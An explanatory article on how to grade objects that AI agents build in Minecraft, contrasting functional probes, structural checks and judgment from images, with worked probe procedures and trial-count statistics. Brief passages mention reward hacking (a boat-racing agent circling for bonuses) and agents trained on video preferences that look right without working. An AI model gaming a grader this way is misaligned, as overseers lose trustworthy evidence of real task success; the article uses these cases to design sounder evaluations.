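# Testing What Agent-Built Objects Do and Judging How They Look: Functional Probes and Appearance-Based Grading

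## What is graded, and the two ways to grade it

An AI agent is a program that carries out an instruction by taking a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game or a 3D design tool. If the instruction is to build something, such as an animal pen or a house, the object that remains when the agent stops is the artifact, as distinct from the actions that produced it. Grading the artifact means deciding whether it meets the instruction. A grader can test what the artifact does or judge from pictures how it looks.

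The two methods can lead to opposite grades. Suppose an agent in Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks, builds a fenced pen with a gate and leads two cows inside. In a screenshot, the fence is unbroken, the gate is shut and the cows stand in the middle. But the agent has left a log against the inside of the fence, and a cow climbs onto it, steps over the fence and wanders off. The pen passes if it is graded from the screenshot but fails if the grader waits ten minutes and counts the cows.

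### Why these tasks come without a score

Researchers often train and score agents with a reward function, a program that returns a number for how well the agent is doing. In chess the number follows from the rules of the game, but the pen has no such rules. The instruction is a few sentences of ordinary language, and many different pens satisfy it, including square or crooked ones, ones that use the house wall as a fourth side, and ones that hold two pigs or four sheep. A program that compared each pen with a single model pen would reject most of the good ones, while one that accepted any closed loop of fence would accept the pen with the log in it.

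The pen task comes from the MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. MineRL is a software package that turns Minecraft into an environment for agents, and BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed the tasks to promote methods for learning what people want from demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback. They argued that a hand-written reward function typically lets the agent score highly without doing what the designer meant. In their example, a boat-racing agent kept circling to collect bonus items and never finished the race. They chose Minecraft because players pursue so many goals in it that the surroundings reveal little about which one the agent should pursue.

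Three of the four tasks were to build the pen, a house and a waterfall, and the fourth was to find a cave. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 37 teams in the first year and 63 in the second. In both years, people watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt.

A program can grade some parts of the BASALT tasks, although *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the tasks as built on concepts that a program cannot easily identify. The organizers wanted such tasks because anyone with an automated evaluation could turn it into a reward function, which would have defeated the purpose of the contest, as lead organizer Rohin Shah explained in his newsletter. When a reader suggested that a program could evaluate some of the sub-tasks, Shah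 agreed that this was possible in Minecraft. The organizers had even considered tasks that a program would score from the game's internal state, which contestants were not allowed to read, but they did not come up with any they liked as much. The lack of an automated score was therefore partly a choice. A test for "beautiful" is hard to program, but a grader outside that contest can have a program count the cows in a pen.

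### The three instructions

The wording of the pen task changed over time in ways that matter to a grader. The 2021 task page, AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*, required the agent to build a pen next to a village house and put in it two animals of a single kind (chickens, cows, pigs or sheep) without harming the village. Harm included taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Under the longer wording in MineRL's documentation, the pen must hold at least two animals of the same kind and none of any other, though the agent may kill strays that get in by accident. The pen must also have at least one gate through which players can easily enter and leave.

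A pen with no gate therefore breaks a written requirement only in the second version, although the 2021 contestants received 64 fence gates and 64 fence posts. Three cows are clearly acceptable in the second version but arguable in the first. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues also wrote that the animals should be penned "such that they could then be bred", a purpose that neither version states. A grader has to determine which wording applies before grading.

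For the house, the agent starts in a randomly chosen type of village. In AIcrowd's wording of *BuildVillageHouse*, it must build a new house in the style of that village and in an appropriate place, for instance beside the path, again without harming the village. Then it gives a brief tour, turning slowly to show the walls and the roof. Matching the style is harder than it sounds because the agent has to pick materials that suit a plains, savannah, taiga or desert village from a starting inventory of thirty kinds of item, which MineRL's documentation lists and which include four kinds of log as well as sandstone, snow and packed ice. The inventory has no door, and the instruction doesn't mention one. Most people would still consider a house nobody can enter a poor house, so the grader must decide how much the word "house" implies.

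The waterfall task begins in steep hills. The agent must use a bucket of water to make a "beautiful" waterfall, then move to a good spot and frame a pleasing view of it. The agent's view when it ends the attempt counts as its photograph; in 2021 the agent marked that moment by throwing a snowball. Shah and colleagues wanted judges to consider both whether the agent had made a waterfall and how attractive the photograph was. Their baseline agent, trained to imitate human players, showed why the first criterion needed stating. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not create any, so its final picture might well have contained a waterfall that it had not built.

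These distinctions mattered less for the weakest entries. Shah and colleagues reported in their retrospective that the 2021 contestants made little progress on the house and all scored about the same. A few stray blocks on a lawn fail as a house under any grading method. More competent builders make mistakes like the pen with the log in it, and graders will see more of these mistakes as agents improve.

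### The Minecraft rules behind the examples

The Minecraft world is a grid of blocks, and the game stores the kind of block at each position. Time advances in steps called ticks. The game normally runs 20 ticks a second, according to the wiki article *Tick*, but it runs fewer when the computer cannot keep up. Most events in the game follow the tick count rather than real time, so the ten-minute test of the cow pen should last 12,000 ticks, even if that takes longer than ten minutes. The agents also have limits of 6,000 steps for the pen and the waterfall and 14,400 for the house, or five and twelve minutes at normal speed.

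A fence looks one block high but stops creatures as though it were one and a half blocks high, which is more than most of them can jump. A creature standing on a full block beside the fence has only half a block left to climb. On the bug tracker Mojira, a player reported that villagers jumped onto the logs at the edge of a farm, walked over the neighbouring fence and trapped themselves on the other side. Those villagers were getting in, but the heights are the same for a creature getting out. The player recommended leaving a block of empty air on each side of a fence to stop any creature from crossing. In Mojang's bug report *Fences on side of blocks allow for jumping over fence/auto jump*, another player found that a low fence fixed to the side of a block gave enough of a step to jump onto the fence above. Mojang marked the report "Works As Intended", so a grader should treat such steps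 as part of the game.

A pen can also look broken and still work. Wooden fences do not connect to fences made of nether brick, another building material, so a pen built of both has a visible gap where they meet. A player can slip through the gap but animals cannot, so the pen could still hold its cows.

Villagers go through wooden doors but cannot open fence gates, according to the games site Sportskeeda. A villager can therefore test the door of a house, but testing the clause about the pen's gate, which concerns players, requires a player character controlled by a person or a program.

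One bucket of water is enough for a large waterfall, and two give an unlimited supply, as Shah and colleagues noted in the proposal. Water also spreads sideways where it lands, which matters if there is a farm at the bottom of the hill. A grader who needs to know exactly how far it spreads can empty a bucket on level ground, in the version of the game the agent used, and count the blocks.

### Three methods

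A functional probe is a test that acts on the finished artifact, or puts something in it, and checks what happens. Examples include leaving two cows in the pen and walking a character through the door of the house.

In appearance-based grading, a person or a model judges the artifact from images or video, without interacting with it. This method suits the waterfall's beauty and the style of the house, and graders also use it for many other things because images are easy to get.

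A structural check analyzes the artifact's stored geometry or blocks without running the world. For the pen, a program could start from a square inside the fence and work out whether any path along the ground leads outside. It would find a missing fence post that a screenshot from the wrong side didn't show. It would still pass the pen with the log, unless its author had written it to account for logs.

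The methods differ in the resources they require, how many kinds of failure they can detect, and how easily a builder can satisfy the grader without satisfying the instruction. Their names tend to combine two separate choices, so it helps to distinguish those choices before comparing the methods.

### Acting on the artifact, and reading the result

A grader can act on the artifact or only observe it, and either a program or a judge can read the result. A judge here is a person or a judge model, which is an AI model that scores an artifact from images, video or text. The two choices are independent, so there are four ways to check whether the pen holds its animals.

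| | A program reads the result | A judge reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader only observes the pen** | A program searches the stored blocks for a gap in the fence. | A person or judge model looks at screenshots and decides whether the fence is closed. |
| **The grader acts on the pen** | The grader shuts two cows in and lets 12,000 ticks pass; a program compares the cows' positions with the pen's boundary. | The grader does the same and films it; a person or judge model watches the film and decides whether a cow got out. |

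Judges in the BASALT contests only watched videos, and nobody interacted with the pen after the agent stopped. The videos covered the whole attempt, so the judges saw the agent's actions as well as the artifact. This is useful for judging the clause about harm, since an attack on a villager leaves no mark on the pen.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) also automated some of the observation. It presents a large collection of recordings of people doing the BASALT tasks, with two rough measures of progress. The first is the number of right mouse clicks, a stand-in for the number of blocks placed. A typical house recording had about 180 clicks, and a pen or a waterfall had between 20 and 40. The second measure counts a recording as a success if the player ended it by hand, rather than dying or running out of time. Both measures are easy to compute, but unlike a structural check,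 they use the record of the player's actions and not the artifact. A player who built the leaking pen and then ended the recording would count as a success.

Some graders are hard to classify as either programs or judge models. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) described the agent that won the 2021 contest. They labelled 81,888 game images by hand and trained a neural network to assign the same labels, one of which, "good_pen_view", meant that the agent had framed a pen with animals in view. The agent used the network's labels to choose what to do next. The network could be turned into a grader that runs without a person, as a program does. But nobody could write down the rule by which it recognizes a good view of a pen, and it would probably accept the pen with the log, so for grading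 purposes it belongs with the judge models.

A test in which a judge model watches a mechanism run is a functional probe, though people misclassify this combination more easily than any other. Suppose a house has a door that should open when someone presses a button on the outside wall. The grader presses the button, films the next hundred ticks, and asks a judge model whether the door opened and stayed open long enough for someone to walk in. The model receives only pictures, but they record something the grader made happen. A still image of the same wall would show a door and a button, but not whether the button opens the door. A program could check this just as well, since the game stores whether a door is open. A judge is more useful when no stored value holds the answer, such as whether a stream comes down as a clean fall or a mess of separate trickles after the grader breaks the block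 holding it back.

Keeping the two choices separate also helps when a grade is wrong. If a judge model passed the leaking pen based on a screenshot, a better model might still miss the log, so it would be better to test the pen by putting cows in it. If the model passed the pen after watching a video in which a cow escaped, the probe exposed the leak but the model misjudged the video. The grader can then keep the cows and have a program check their positions.

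## Deciding which requirements are about looks and which about function

An instruction to build something usually combines requirements that need different tests. "A new house in the style of the village" has to be usable as a house and has to look like it belongs in the village. Before choosing a method, the grader should list each requirement separately, with an observation that would show the artifact had failed it.

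If that observation is an event, such as a cow walking off across the field, the requirement is functional, and the grader has to give the event a chance to happen. If it is a viewer's opinion, such as that the house looks out of place, the requirement is about looks. Some requirements are neither. A program can read the number of cows in a pen from stored data, and a grader can detect damage to the village only by comparing it with its earlier state.

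It helps to think about how an object could fail rather than how it could succeed. People who imagine a good pen tend to picture a closed fence with two cows inside, which the pen with the log matches, but they are more likely to picture a cow outside the fence when they imagine a bad one.

Requirements may have to be split word by word. In the longer wording of the pen task, the clause about the gate contains a stored fact (there is a gate), a function (players can go in and out) and a matter of degree (they can do so easily). Testing "easily" requires a threshold, such as the player never having to jump or break a block.

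If a requirement is still hard to classify, the grader can imagine two artifacts that look the same from every side. If one could meet the requirement while the other failed it, the requirement is about function, and pictures can't show whether it is met. For example, two houses may have the same door and button, but the wiring behind the wall may be intact in only one. Style requirements depend on appearance instead. A sandstone house and a spruce house may shelter a player equally well, but only the spruce house suits a snowy village.

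| Task | Requirement | Sign of failure | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Holds at least two animals of one kind and no others | A count finds one cow, or two cows and a pig | Stored facts |
| Pen | Keeps the animals in | A cow gets out as time passes | Function |
| Pen | Lets players in and out through a gate | A player character cannot get through | Function |
| Pen | Stands next to a village house | The nearest house is beyond an agreed distance | Stored facts |
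| House | Gives shelter to someone who goes in (implied) | A character cannot get in, or rain falls on the floor | Function |
| House | Matches the style of the village | Viewers pick it out as foreign among its neighbours | Looks |
| House | Stands in an appropriate place | It blocks the path, or viewers find its position odd | Function and looks |
| House | Gets a tour that shows the walls and roof | One wall never appears in the video | The recording |
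| Waterfall | Is the agent's own work | No water falls there, or it fell there already | Comparison of before and after |
| Waterfall | Is beautiful | Viewers do not find it beautiful | Looks |
| Waterfall | Appears in a pleasing final view | The last frame cuts off half the fall | Looks |
| Pen and house | Does no harm to the village | A farm has lost blocks, or a villager is missing | Comparison of before and after, and the recording |

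To check for harm, the grader needs a copy of the world from before the agent started. A program can list every block that has changed since, but many of the changes will be harmless. The 2022 competition page, which Milani and colleagues reprinted in their retrospective, allowed agents to reshape the ground to make room for a building and to break blocks they had misplaced. The program should therefore check whether parts of existing houses and farms, villagers, or animals from older pens are missing. Counting the animals in older pens would catch an agent that filled its own pen with a neighbour's animals, which testing the new fence would not reveal.

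Villages also change on their own, as crops grow and villagers wander. The grader can measure how much by running a copy of the same world for the same number of ticks without an agent. An attack that a villager survives may be visible only in the recording.

Implied requirements cause more disagreement than written ones. The house instruction doesn't mention a door, but GoUp, the team that won in 2022, scripted fixed routines for building pillars, walls and doors. Its members evidently thought a house should have a door, but whether it should depends on what a house is for.

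### Four accounts of function

A fence keeps cows in, but it also casts a shadow and blocks a shortcut across the field. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which of an object's effects is its function. These all give the same answer for a sound fence, but they give different answers for objects that do only some of what their kind usually does, such as a door fixed to a solid wall for decoration, a pen that holds cows but not chickens, or a weatherproof house with no bed.

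The simplest account of an object's function appeals to what its maker intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (2004) defines an artifact as something that a maker intentionally produced for a certain purpose. When an AI agent builds the object, the purpose comes from whoever wrote the instruction, so that person's intention is the relevant one. The instruction may not state that intention. For example, an instruction to build an animal pen might not mention that Minecraft players pen animals to breed them for a steady supply of food, as Milani and colleagues explain in *BEDD*.

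Users can also give an object a function that no maker intended. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged upright in a mosaic, where local people used it as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to tell the time, even though nobody put it there for that purpose. He suggested that a block of wood likewise becomes a door stop through regular use as one.

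On another account, which Larry Wright proposed in 1973, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, this idea reoriented the whole debate. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windshield wipers, which are on a car because they clear water from the glass. Cummins objected that what a part actually does cannot have caused anyone to install it; at most, the designer's belief about what it would do was the cause. For artifacts, this objection leads back towards defining function by the designer's intention.

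*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains an object's function by its history. Roughly, an object has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier objects that performed that function and exists because they performed it. It can also get its function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function is to achieve some result by making things of that kind. This covers new designs that copy nothing.

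Millikan wanted an account of function that covers objects that don't work. She pointed out that a can opener that will not open any can is still a can opener, while a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. She compared an object's present abilities to the red of litmus paper, which is a sign of acidity but not acidity itself. On this view, an animal pen that lets animals escape is a defective pen, and the standard it fails to meet existed before anyone tested it. A hollow in a hillside that happens to trap two cows isn't a pen, however well it holds them. The waterfall task relies on a similar distinction, since a natural waterfall and one poured from a bucket can be identical block for block, but only the poured one meets the instruction.

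*Doing Things with Things* contrasts proper functions, which are what a thing is supposed to do, with system functions, a notion that comes from Cummins. In his definition, a part x functions as a φ in a system s if x can φ in s and a sound explanation of some ability of s relies on x's ability to φ. His example is an assembly line, which can turn out a product because each worker and machine does a simpler job. A pen's ability to hold cows and admit players can be analyzed in the same way. The fence stops the cows, the gate opens for players but not for cows, and the ground beside the fence offers no step up. When a pen fails, the grader can examine each of these parts.

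Cummins's definition has two drawbacks for grading. First, a gate that cannot open does not have the function of opening, so it counts as a gate-shaped object that does something else, not as a broken gate. Millikan raised this objection, although she found his notion illuminating where it applies. Second, the grader must choose which ability of the whole to explain. Cummins knew that someone could choose to explain the noises of the circulatory system and conclude that the heart's function is to throb. He replied that talk of functions is more useful the bigger the gap between what the parts do and what the whole can do, and he accepted that this was a matter of degree.

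In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) explain an object's function through how people use it. A use plan is a series of considered actions that leads to a goal and involves handling objects. For example, someone fills a coffee pot with water and puts grounds in the filter to make a fresh cup of coffee. An object's function is the ability that makes such a plan work. To be justified in ascribing that function, a person must believe, and have reason to believe, that the object has the ability and that the plan succeeds partly because of it. The person must also have passed the plan on to others or have received it, together with the designer's assurance that it works.

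The same object can then have different functions. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another. Houkes and Vermaas limit this by prioritizing plans with social standing, usually because recognized designers made them, so a screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener even though it can open a tin of paint. But their account still makes the Rhine a cooling agent at some points along its course and swimming water at others, which they call a curious consequence rather than a refutation. In the end, they distinguish artifacts from natural objects by whether people made them, and use plans only to sort artifacts into kinds.

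The use plan is the most practical of these ideas for a grader because it is nearly a test script. A plan for the pen might be to lead two cows in with wheat, shut the gate, leave, come back later and feed the cows so that they breed. Each step can fail in an observable way. *Use Plans* names effectiveness and efficiency as the main standards for such plans, and a grader can test the word "easily" in the gate clause by measuring efficiency.

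### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose an agent fixes a door to a solid wall. On Millikan's account, if it is a copy of ordinary doors, which people keep making because doors let them through, it is defective. If it is a copy of the false doors that architects add for symmetry, its function is to look like a door, which it does. On Cummins's account, its function isn't to let people in, because it can't, but its function may be to help the wall resemble the neighbours' walls. On the intention and use-plan accounts, its function depends on whether anyone was supposed to walk through it.

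The grader can avoid most of this dispute by requiring the house to have a working entrance, rather than requiring each door to work. A false door is then acceptable as long as characters can enter elsewhere, such as round the back. If it is the only door, the house fails because a character who tries to enter is blocked by the wall.

A pen might have a stone wall on one side with a hole one block high at its foot. A chicken can walk through the hole, but a cow is too tall. Under the 2022 page, the agent could choose among five kinds of animal (the four from 2021 plus rabbits), so an agent that chose cows has done what the organizers intended. Houkes and Vermaas would agree, because keeping chickens belongs to a different plan. Cummins's analysis gives separate answers for holding cows and holding chickens, and does not rank them. Millikan's answer depends on whether the pen descends from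 cow pens or from livestock pens in general, which is hard to say of something built in Minecraft. The grader should test the pen with cows. If the instruction were to build "a pen for farm animals", the grader should release chickens too, and the hole would matter.

For the house with no bed, the disagreement is about whether sleep is part of the function, since nobody doubts that shelter is. Minecraft players use beds to skip the night, so a plan for spending the night in a house may well include one. The history of the houses players build for themselves also supports counting sleep as part of the function. On Cummins's account, the house simply lacks one ability and has others. As for intention, the instruction contestants received does not mention a bed. *BEDD* describes the agent as building a house "for itself", which suggests somewhere to live, but that is too weak a hint to justify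 failing a builder for leaving out the bed.

When the accounts disagree like this, the instruction is usually ambiguous. The grader should choose one interpretation before seeing any artifacts, write it down and apply it to every builder. A grader who wants a bed can then say so in the instruction.

### When looks are the goal

The water in the waterfall task doesn't need to do anything once it is falling. The task also requires beauty, which here depends on how the waterfall looks to people, so judging a picture tests that requirement directly.

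People can use an object just by looking at it. Houkes and Vermaas point out that an airplane becomes a museum piece when it goes out of service and on display. Passengers need the engines to start, but a museum visitor plans only to walk around and look, which works equally well if the engine casings are empty.

To find out whether looks are the goal, the grader can ask what the person who gave the instruction would lose if the object were replaced by one that looked identical but did nothing else. They would lose nothing if the requirement was the style of the house, but a pen that only looked right would let the cows escape. The waterfall is an intermediate case, because a column of blue glass might look just as pretty without being a waterfall. A program can confirm that the blocks are water, and the judge can then concentrate on beauty.

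Even when looks are the goal, the grader has to know which views count. The grader judges the waterfall photograph by its final frame, so an ugly pool behind the camera does not matter. The house tour has to show all the walls and the roof, so an unfinished back wall counts against the house. The house also has to match a style, but the organizers told contestants on the 2022 page that they did not need to copy an existing house exactly and that slight deviations within the style were more interesting. A program that scored each house by how many blocks it shared with its neighbour would therefore favour the copies that interested the organizers less.

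### When looks are evidence of function

People also use looks to judge function, and they are often right. Someone who has never seen a particular chair can tell at a glance that they could sit on it. In the early 1990s, the computer-vision researchers Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer built a program, GRUFF, on this principle. It checked an object's shape for what sitting requires, such as a roughly level surface of a suitable size and height, stable support beneath it and free space above, rather than comparing the object with stored models of chairs. GRUFF could therefore recognize chairs of very different designs, much as a grader has to do with pens.

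GRUFF worked from three-dimensional shape descriptions, so in grading terms it is more like a structural check than a judgment from photographs. But the argument also applies to images. If a function depends on shape and the image shows that shape, looks are good evidence of function. For example, a missing side of a fence is as clear in a picture as in the stored blocks.

A picture is weaker evidence of function when the function depends on something that doesn't show, such as the height at which a fence stops a cow or the wiring behind a button. A picture also doesn't show what happens after it is taken, such as where water will have spread a minute after the agent empties the bucket.

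How an artifact came to look as it does also affects how well its looks indicate its function. Millikan held that in the actual world, the right present properties are an infallible sign of function, because nothing so well organized exists without a history of serving that function. But she meant everything an object is disposed to do, of which its looks are only a small part. The history may also be different for an AI builder. KAIROS, a team that won a research prize in 2022, trained its agent partly on people's choices between pairs of videos. This kind of training favours whatever looks good on video, whether or not it works, so a convincing picture from such an agent is weaker evidence of function than the same picture from a player who needs somewhere to keep cows.

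Pictures are therefore more useful for rejecting a pen than for accepting one. A grader with a thousand pens can use screenshots to reject those with a missing side, then run the ten-minute test with live cows only on the rest.

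## Writing and running a functional probe

To test a functional requirement, the grader has to do something to the artifact and judge what happens next. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, introduced SciCrafter, a set of Minecraft tasks in which an agent builds a circuit and a program tests it. They define each task as (I, s₀, u, φ), where I is the instruction and s₀ is the state of the world when the agent starts. The stimulus u is what the grader does to the finished artifact, such as pressing a button. The checker φ is the rule that reads the recorded result and returns pass or fail.

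The agent builds until it decides to stop, which leaves the world in a final state s*. The grader applies the stimulus u to s*, lets the game run, and records the state of the world at every tick. The record begins with u(s*), and the game's rules produce each later state from the one before. The artifact succeeds if φ returns 1 for the whole record.

A probe therefore starts from a saved copy of the world exactly as the agent left it. It also needs a checker that covers every requirement. Zhou and colleagues put the timing tolerances and any limits on space or materials into φ along with the main requirement. A limit that appears only in the instruction has no effect on the result.

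### Lamps that have to light on time

SciCrafter's circuits use redstone, a Minecraft material that carries power from a switch to other blocks. The agent has a button, redstone dust for the wiring, repeaters (which boost and delay the signal), torches, lamps, stone and glass. It must make 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 lamps light in a required pattern after one press of the button. Depending on the task, the lamps must all light together, light one after another with set delays, or stay lit for a set time. The evaluator records whether each lamp is on at every tick and generally allows an error of one tick.

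For lamps that must light together, the rule is |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ 1 for every pair, where tᵢ is the tick at which lamp i first comes on. This rule is undefined for lamps that never light, so SciCrafter separately checks that they all do. Similarly, the checker for the pen must first confirm that there are cows inside, because "no cow is outside the fence" is true of an empty pen.

For lamps that must light in sequence, the rule is |tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ − δᵢ| ≤ 1, where tᵢ is the tick when lamp i lights and δᵢ is the required delay before the next lamp. The easiest of these tasks requires delays of 1, 2 and 1 ticks. A required delay of one tick allows an actual delay of zero, so the first two lamps could light together even though the instruction requires them to light in order. A grader should compare the tolerance with the smallest difference that matters. The grader should also check the unit, because redstone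 players often count in "redstone ticks" of a tenth of a second, each equal to two game ticks.

Even in the simplest lamp task, a circuit can look plausible but fail at the first press of the button. A pressed button powers the solid block behind it, and that block powers the dust beside it. If the agent leaves out the block, pressing the button lights nothing, even if all the wiring and lamps are in place. Zhou and colleagues also built some faulty devices themselves to illustrate how circuits fail. In one, all 112 pieces of wire and all 32 lamps were in the right places, but a block of glass replaced the stone in the middle. Glass does not conduct redstone power, so pressing the button lit no lamps.

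Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, built a working device in 26% of its attempts, though stronger models have come out since. While building, the agents could press the button up to 50 times per task. They saw which blocks changed but not whether the device passed the check, so they had to judge this themselves.

The full record is worth keeping along with the verdict. Another of the faulty devices lacked its outer wiring and lit only 24 of its 32 lamps. It gets the same failing verdict as the device with the glass block, but the record shows which lamps stayed dark and therefore where to look for the fault.

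### Setting the pass rule before anyone builds

The lamp tasks come with exact numbers, but most building instructions do not, so the grader has to write the pass rule. The grader should do this before anyone builds anything, because a grader who has already watched a door stay open for five ticks may decide that five ticks are enough.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) enforces this order. Its benchmark has 108 tasks in which agents build browser games from a written specification. A separate AI agent writes the acceptance criteria from the rest of the specification before any game exists. A reader of the specification then splits each criterion into smaller items and fixes their wording before anyone looks at a finished game's code. Every game for a given task is checked against the same items.

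The test code comes later, because each agent organizes its game differently. Suppose the specification sets the windup before an attack at 30% of the time between attacks, which is 0.3 seconds at one attack a second. One game might store the windup as a number that the test can read. In another, the test might have to subtract the time the attack started from the time it landed. The expected value is 0.3 seconds in both. Likewise, a Minecraft grader has to look at each pen to find its gate, but the rule about what a player must be able to do there stays the same.

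The test writers work on a copy of the game. They can add code that exposes its state, but they cannot change its rules and must reach each test's starting conditions through the game's normal operations. Several writers independently write tests for each item. A reviewer then audits the tests and may revise them once, changing only test code.

Expected values must come from the specification, not from the game under test. Suppose an ordinary hit does 100 points of damage and the specification requires a critical hit to do double, so the expected value is 200. If the game multiplies by 1.5 instead, a test writer who copies the formula from its code will expect 150, observe 150 and pass a game that breaks the specification. A checker for the pen would have a similar flaw if it counted the animals at the start and required the same number at the end. It would pass a pen that only ever held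 one cow, even though the instruction requires two.

When the specification gives no value, Bai and colleagues tell test writers not to make one up or rely on undefined words such as "nearby" or "sufficient", but to mark the affected part of the test as awaiting confirmation. This is harder to do with the BASALT instructions. The pen instruction, for example, does not say how long the animals must stay in, so the grader chose the ten minutes in the cow test. Graders can't avoid making such choices, but they can list them separately from the values the instruction gives, so that anyone who disputes a grade can see which kind of value the grade depended on.

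A test may also produce no result. If the test program crashes, Bai and colleagues log an infrastructure error and leave the criterion out of the score rather than counting it as a failure. But if running the test proves that the game itself prevents the required action, they score the criterion zero. Likewise, a pen test has no result if the server crashes halfway through the ten minutes, but the pen fails if the agent has buried its gate under dirt.

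### Releasing animals into the pen

A fixture is anything the grader places in the world for a probe. The fixtures in the pen probe are a player character and two animals of the kind the agent chose, in this case cows.

1. Load a fresh copy of the world as the agent left it. Count the agent's own animals, since their number is a separate requirement, and then remove them from the copy.
2. Mark the ground that lies inside the fence.
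3. Place two adult cows on free squares inside, chosen at random, and note the identifier that the game gives each one.
4. Stand the player character a few blocks outside the fence, with empty hands.
5. Let 12,000 ticks pass and record the position of both cows at every tick.
6. Pass the pen if both cows are alive and within the outer edge of the fence at every tick.

The player character is there because Minecraft stops simulating parts of the world that are far from every player, and a cow that isn't moving can't escape. If the cows have barely moved after ten minutes, the trial is inconclusive. The character's hands are empty because cows follow a player who is holding wheat. The grader can also set the game to peaceful difficulty, which removes monsters that could explode and blow a hole in a sound fence.

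Minecraft has tools for writing such tests. The sample in Microsoft's *Building your first GameTest* creates a fox and a chicken, confirms that the chicken is there, and succeeds once no chicken remains in the test area. This works for an event that only has to happen once, such as a door opening. The pen test needs to check at every tick that no cow is outside, because a cow that escapes in the second minute might wander back by the tenth.

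A version of the same sample in JaylyDev's *Script API* tracks one particular chicken rather than checking for any chicken. The pen checker should also track individual animals, because a stray cow could wander in as a test cow gets out, leaving the count at two. The sample's limit of 400 ticks, or 20 seconds, would be far too short for the pen. The checker should also record deaths, because a missing animal may be dead; the sample's code labels the fox as the attacker and the chicken as the victim.

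### Walking through the door and back

For the house, the grader uses a player character controlled by a program. It can walk, open doors and press buttons, but it cannot break or place blocks.

1. Find the doors in the stored blocks. For the door under test, choose one spot on the floor inside and one on the ground outside.
2. Place the character on the outdoor spot.
3. Have it open the door, walk to the indoor spot and wait there for 100 ticks.
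4. Have it return to the outdoor spot by the same door.
5. Pass the entrance if the character went through the doorway in both directions and took no more than 200 ticks each way.

The wait matters if the door opens with a button on the outside wall. The door closes behind the character, who is trapped if there is no button or other control inside. A probe that tested only whether the character could enter would pass this house.

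The checker tests whether the character's path goes through the doorway, as well as where it ends, because the character could also reach the indoor spot through a gap in an unfinished back wall. If the house has several doors, the grader can try each in turn, since only one has to work.

Bai and colleagues tell test writers to record separately whether a path exists in the map data and whether the character can follow it. A route-finding program might plot a path through a door that never opens. The test can also fail a usable route if the character gets stuck on a doorstep that any human player would hop over. Before recording a failure, the grader should have a person try the same route by hand.

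They also ask for tests of cases that should be refused and cases at the limit. For the door with a button, the refusal test checks that the door stays shut when nobody presses the button. The limit test has the character press the button from as far away as the game allows and then walk in, which shows whether the door stays open long enough.

### Letting the water run

The agent has already poured the water, so the waterfall probe's only fixture is a player character to keep the area active. The stimulus is the passage of time, which lets the water finish falling. An agent may end its attempt moments after emptying the bucket, leaving only the top of the waterfall in the saved world.

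1. Load the world as the agent left it, along with a copy from before the agent started.
2. Let the first copy run until no water block has changed for 100 ticks, recording the position of every water block at each tick.
3. Subtract the water that was there before the agent started.
4. Pass the waterfall if the remaining water includes an unbroken drop of at least the agreed height.

The waterfall instruction gives no minimum height, so the grader must set one in advance. A minimum of three blocks would exclude a puddle running off a single step. The record also shows where the water went after it landed. The instruction doesn't mention harm to a village, so a flooded farm isn't a failure, but a grader who adds a clause about village harm can use the same record to check for it.

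The most likely fault in this probe is that the water reaches the edge of the area the game is simulating and stops there, so in the record it looks as though it has settled. Moving the character downhill and running the probe again will show whether the water had actually settled.

If there was already a stream nearby, subtracting the water that was there before may not show whether the agent made the waterfall. The grader can load another copy of the world, remove only the water sources the agent added, and let the game run. If the waterfall dries up, the agent's water was feeding it.

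### How many trials a pen needs

The door and the water usually do the same thing each time, so one careful run of each is often enough. Cows wander at random, so the cow in a leaky pen might spend ten minutes in the far corner and never go near the log.

Suppose a leaky pen loses an animal with probability p in each trial. The pen holds the animal in all k independent trials with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of seeing at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.10, this chance is 94.8% after 28 trials and 95.3% after 29, so a grader who wants at least a 95% chance of catching such a pen needs 29 trials.

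| Chance of an escape in one trial | Detected in 3 trials | Detected in 10 trials | Trials needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 57.8% | 94.4% | 11 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 299 |

Zhou and colleagues told one of their agents to repeat each of its redstone experiments three times. That is reasonable for circuits that behave the same way each time, but a pen that leaks in 10% of trials would pass all three almost three-quarters of the time.

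If the rule is that no animal may get out, the grader can stop at the first escape. For a pen that lets an animal out in 10% of trials, that takes about ten trials on average. A sound pen needs all 29 trials, which at ten minutes each is nearly five hours of game time, although separate copies can run in parallel.

A pen with no escapes in n trials may still leak, but its escape rate is probably low. The highest escape rate that would go undetected at least 5% of the time is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n. After 29 trials without an escape, the approximation gives an upper bound of 10.3%, and the exact bound is 9.8%. After 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. The approximation is poor for small n: at ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. A pen with an escape rate above the exact bound would lose at least one animal in more than 95% of such test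 series. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the pen's escape rate is below the bound.

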